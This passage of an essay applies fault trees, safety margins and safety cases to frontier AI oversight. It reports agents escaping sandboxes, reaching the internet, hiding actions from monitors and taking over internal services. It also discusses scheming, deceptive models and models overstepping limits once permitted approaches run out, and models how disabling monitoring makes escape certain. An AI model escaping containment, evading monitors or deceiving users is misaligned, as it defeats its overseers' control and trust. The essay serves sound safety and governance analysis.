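Developers can address the problem with premise 4 by counting joint misses directly. This is much easier for software than for valves, because a developer can run two classifiers on the same thousand harmful inputs. Suppose each misses 50 of them. If their misses were independent, the expected number of joint misses would be 2.5. If the developer finds 20, the joint miss rate is 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.2 to 3.1 per cent. That is eight times the rate obtained by multiplying the two individual miss rates. The developer doesn't need to know why the layers fail together, but the count holds only for inputs like those in the test, so premise 3 still has to be true.

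### An agent that tries again

Counting joint misses works less well for isolation, because an agent can respond to a failed attempt by trying another route. Suppose each attempt to leave the sandbox succeeds with a probability of one in a thousand, independently of the others. An agent that can try without limit will eventually get out. If the monitoring detects each failed attempt with a probability of 10 per cent and then ends the run, the chance of an escape is only

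0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.1) ≈ 1 per cent

But an agent that first disables the monitoring is again certain to escape. The isolation's failure probability therefore depends on whether the monitoring is working, so a developer who measures the two separately can't simply multiply the results.

OpenAI tested this combination when it paused training in September 2026. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research systems, and that the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is useful evidence because it concerns a joint failure, but it leaves open how many routes, if any, would take more effort to exploit.

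METR and Redwood Research found one weakness of this kind in a separate pilot review. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), agents could have used it to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the patches.

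A fault tree is still a good way to find shared causes of failure in AI safety layers. The failure probabilities calculated from it deserve little trust until someone has tested the layers together against an agent trying to get past all of them.

### What a margin would measure

A margin needs a load and a capacity measured on the same scale, such as metres for a flood wall. For an AI safety layer, possible scales include task length, the capability of the model behind the layer, and the effort someone puts into defeating the layer.

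Task length is easy to measure, and developers can test beyond the lengths they expect in use, for example by running tasks of 5,000 actions when they expect 1,000. If the risk per action is constant, the total risk rises smoothly, with no cliff edge. But in the 2026 incidents, models often overstepped their limits because they had run out of permitted approaches, which may happen after 20 actions in one task and never in another. A margin in task length doesn't help with this, just as the shear ram's reserve of hydraulic pressure didn't help against an off-centre pipe. Testers also have to include tasks that the model can't finish within its limits.

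Capability is the scale that OpenAI proposed in November 2026. Companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set threshold. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on *perplexity*, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the model gave one token a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, its perplexity over the two is 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

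Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The second limitation is more serious for a safety margin, because step-by-step reasoning may be what helps an agent plan an escape from its sandbox. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, which come from the company's internal code.

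Even with a perfect measure of capability, the layer's capacity would change from one model to the next. OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable, so it wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on monitoring. Suppose a monitor has a margin of 30 points on some scale, and each new model adds 5 points of load. The margin lasts for six models if the monitor's capacity is constant, but only three if each model also reduces that capacity by 5 points.

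More capable models are not consistently more or less restrained. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it deceived users more than its predecessor and was more willing to go beyond its task without permission, according to a newspaper report quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. But at Anthropic, the newest models did best in the sandbox tests. A developer therefore has to test each model, because the previous one is a poor guide to its behaviour.

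### Hours of attack as the load

Effort is the most promising of the three scales. Capacity is the number of hours skilled attackers need to defeat the layer, and load is the number of hours real attackers will spend on it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company has its strongest models continuously attack its isolation.

Testing a repaired sandbox can take a very large effort. Suppose agents search it for 10,000 hours and find no gap. By the rule for clean test records, agents of this kind find at most about one gap in 3,300 hours. But a training run with 1,000 agents uses 24,000 agent-hours a day, so the test result is still compatible with seven gaps on the first day. To limit the chance of any gap on that day to 10 per cent, the testers would need about 680,000 hours of searching without finding a gap, which is 28 times the agent-hours in a day of training.

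This calculation is pessimistic because most agents in training are not looking for gaps, but it is also optimistic because the model may become more capable than the version that carried out the test. OpenAI proposes to attack its sandboxes with checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during the training run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This would reduce the difference in capability but not remove it, because training continues after each checkpoint.

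An undiscovered software flaw is also a cliff edge, because the isolation may fail completely once an agent finds it. Testers can search for such flaws by giving today's model advantages that an agent in training would not have, such as the source code, hints and much more time. Nobody knows how much extra time makes up for the difference between this model and the next, so the test may reveal a flaw without showing when a model will find it unaided.

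Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, warns against waiting until a model is near the edge, comparing this to braking close to a cliff with brakes that may be weaker than expected. A developer's stopping distance depends on how long it takes to test, decide and stop. If a measure of capability doubles every four months and the developer needs two months to do all three, the measure rises by 41 per cent in that time. The threshold has to leave room for at least that much growth, even if the developer knows exactly where the edge is.

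The stress tests after Fukushima offer a way round this problem, because they measured the margin as an amount of time. A developer can assume that the isolation has already failed, then compare the time until serious harm with the time needed to stop the agent. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a serious violation, so the response takes up to an hour if everything works. In July, agents reached the internet three days before they compromised Hugging Face's systems, so an hour would have been enough. But an agent could publish a password in its first minute online, and the isolation itself has to prevent harm that fast.

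### Safety cases for AI models

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) is an early statement of the idea that developers of the most capable models should explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The arguments usually take one of three forms, which Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, summarise. Each has its own weak point:

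| Form | Claim | How the claim could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model lacks the dangerous capability | The testers did not bring out everything the model can do, or a user gives it better tools |
| Control | Safeguards prevent harm even if the model has the capability | The safeguards share a cause of failure or meet untested conditions |
| Alignment | The model is unlikely to attempt harm | The model recognises tests and behaves differently elsewhere |

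Suppose a company argues that its safeguards keep people from using its model to build a weapon, because expert testers tried for 500 hours and obtained nothing useful. This safety case assumes that real attackers will not try harder or better than the testers did, which is similar to assumption A1 in the relief valve's case. If 10,000 people each try for an hour after release, they spend twenty times as many hours as the testers. Their successes are also not independent, because one person can publish a method that works for everyone.

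Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI safety cases for mostly arguing that a model is safe to release because the developer found nothing wrong with it. They compare this with aircraft engines, whose safety arguments cover engineering decisions throughout development as well as bird-strike tests. An AI developer could similarly explain how it changed the training to limit what the model can do with biological or chemical weapons.

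They also criticise a published example in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests on evidence without an argument connecting the two. A reader of such a case can't see what the tests assume. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely confirms a decision already taken.

The comparison with aircraft is limited because an engine designer can usually explain why a thicker blade is stronger, whereas an AI developer may know only that a change in training improved the test results. In that case, evidence from development is again just evidence from tests. But the criticism applies well to Mythos 5, because a safety case that covered development would have had to justify leaving out the exercises in accepting failure.

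Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubts that the established methods can be applied to advanced AI until hard scientific problems are solved. Safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary between the system and its environment, then state the conditions in which the system will work. A relief valve's boundary stays where the engineer drew it, but OpenAI's agents moved theirs by taking over an internal service that was supposed to be part of their environment. Anyone writing a safety case for such agents therefore has to draw the boundary and also argue that the agents can't move it.

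### Whether anyone understands the case

A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) think this evidence is becoming less reliable, because companies decide under growing time pressure and AI can write documents that look coherent even if nobody understands them. The use of AI to write safety cases also threatens premise 4. If models from one family write the code, monitor it and draft the safety case, the same blind spot could affect all three.

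Barrett and colleagues propose two additional documents. The first records why the understanding behind a decision is sufficient. Its writers must show that the argument is logically sound, rests on facts and fits what outsiders know, and that its simplifications are "true enough" for the decision. Premise 4 is such a simplification. In the two-valve example, assuming independence gave an estimate of the joint failure rate that was 2,500 times too low, so the assumption is not true enough for any decision about adding a second valve.

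The second document concerns the decision-maker, who has to show an ability to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise on each of four subjects: the system and its surroundings, the safety argument, the decision, and the choice of how to frame that decision. This makes twenty checks. The document also records what the decision-maker does not understand and whether it matters.

In the main trial, a fictional robot manufacturer wants to use an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. The danger is *scheming*, in which the agent secretly pursues aims of its own. Barrett and colleagues examine three challenges about timing to the claim that the company could take the agent down:

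- Time passes between detecting a problem and responding to it.
- The agent may become more capable during the period that the claim covers.
- Code that the agent wrote may already be in robots that customers have bought.

Improving the monitor would help least with the third, because switching off the agent does not remove its code from the robots. The company would also need a way to recall or disable the robots.

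Barrett and colleagues found that they could apply the method and that doing so led them to change the system as well as the argument. They designed tests of the decision-maker's understanding, but nobody has taken them, so we don't yet know whether people who pass make better decisions. They also found that companies such as the robot manufacturer would benefit from safety cases for the general-purpose models they buy, but developers don't currently provide them. Without one, the manufacturer has trouble checking premise 2, because it does not know the design range of its most important component.

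### What developers put in writing

Most large developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies that describe how they will handle catastrophic risks. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

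| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Some of the weakest areas are those where a safety case would have to state its assumptions. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. If a company promises to keep risk "acceptable" without defining the term, readers can't tell how large the margin is or whether the company has used it up. For measures against loss of control over a model, companies mostly described research still to be done.

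Stelling and colleagues also assessed whether companies had people who could challenge a decision. Only Anthropic documented in detail a position similar to an executive risk officer, and it scored 75 per cent. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25 per cent for mentioning a related role. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

These scores measure the presence of written commitments rather than their quality, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. Stelling and colleagues note that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The law may also encourage vagueness. California law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, and a vague promise is harder to violate than a precise one. A legislature could avoid this by specifying what a framework must contain, as the EU's Code of Practice does for the companies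 that sign it.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, while training of its most capable models was paused, OpenAI proposed safety cases for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any such run at the frontier. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

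The proposal covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express, developers should correct training tasks that reward cheating, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because the model could learn to write reasoning that scores well, making it useless to monitors. Developers should also keep tamper-proof records of the agents' activity.

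In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the journalist 卜 describes how a safety case for a training run would be approved. A team member who did not write the case looks for flaws and estimates the risk separately in a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If staff do not acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. A discovery that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

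The dissent report and the pause plan are the best parts of the proposal, because they make someone responsible for writing down defeaters and ensure that defeaters have consequences. Feakins and colleagues are wary of a related idea, that reviewers should read a "risk case" alongside the safety case. They point out that the British Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases, and that Haddon-Cave had meant them to replace safety cases. Gao and colleagues had good arguments for a second document written to find faults, and that history is a poor reason to reject one.

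The proposal still relies on premises that may be false. It requires monitoring that reliably catches known kinds of misbehaviour, so premise 3 remains unsettled for unknown kinds. The vetoes may not be independent, because everyone who holds one works for a company that loses money and time when a run stops. Thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff. He doubts that completing the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

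He also suggests an easy change, which is to count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard prevents it. Each prevented attempt is a demand that a layer met successfully, so recording these attempts would supply the count of successes missing from Anthropic's figure of three incidents in 141,006 runs.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, three days after publishing the proposal, citing its security tests, the repairs, and improvements to monitoring and shutdown. The proposal did not cover deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models but only some risks of internal use. In November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced a safety case process, now trained frontier models without live internet access, and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release.

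OpenAI relies most on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls after deployment. This order makes sense, but it means that much of the evidence for alignment comes from models in closed environments. A deployed model has more access and different tasks, so its alignment becomes more important when it is operating outside the conditions in which it was tested. Releasing the model gradually under monitoring reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

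### Arguments for and against using the methods

The best argument for the three methods is that they make people write down assumptions that would otherwise go unnoticed. A safety case for Anthropic's test environments could have stated the claim "programs in this environment cannot reach the internet", named a person responsible for it and included a test result. This would have taken little work and might have prevented the incidents.

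Westover thinks safety cases could make matters worse if regulators use them as permits. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would then have to rely on unprincipled judgement, under great pressure to let development continue, and would approve dangerous models. He prefers limits that don't depend on an argument for safety, such as keeping models out of AI research for six months after developers make them.

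A defender can reply that an honest reviewer will reject the model if no compelling case exists, provided the reviewer has the power to reject it and can bear the consequences. Westover's argument is therefore much stronger against letting companies approve their own safety cases than against writing them. A fixed delay also gives reviewers more time to find a safety case's defeaters. Anthropic announced a modest delay in November, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve its successors, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. In the same month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law requiring risk assessments before each training run and before internal use, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports.

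Another objection is false precision. A fault tree with invented probabilities can produce a figure such as one in 100,000 that looks like a measurement. The remedy is to calculate an upper and a lower bound, as the NRC did for its isolation valves. In the sandbox example, the chance of an escape is 1 per cent if the monitoring keeps working and 100 per cent if the agent can disable it. Neither figure is a prediction, but the difference shows that the developer should test the monitoring's own defences first.

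Attackers who adapt are a harder problem, because a failure rate measured against last month's attacks may be out of date once attackers learn from them. A developer can make a narrower claim, such as that a layer withstood a given number of hours of attack by a given model on a given date. That claim stays true, but it becomes less useful for predicting how the layer will perform against later attacks, and nobody has measured how quickly.

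Finally, AI systems may change faster than anyone can revise the safety case. If each update to a model, its tools or its network has a 5 per cent chance of making some assumption false, the chance that at least one assumption has failed exceeds 50 per cent after 14 updates. A company that updates something every week would get there in just over three months. It can delay this by recording which changes affect which assumptions and repeating only the relevant checks. A program can check the network routes every night, but checking whether an updated model still stops when its task becomes impossible takes new tests, which the company has to finish before the next update.
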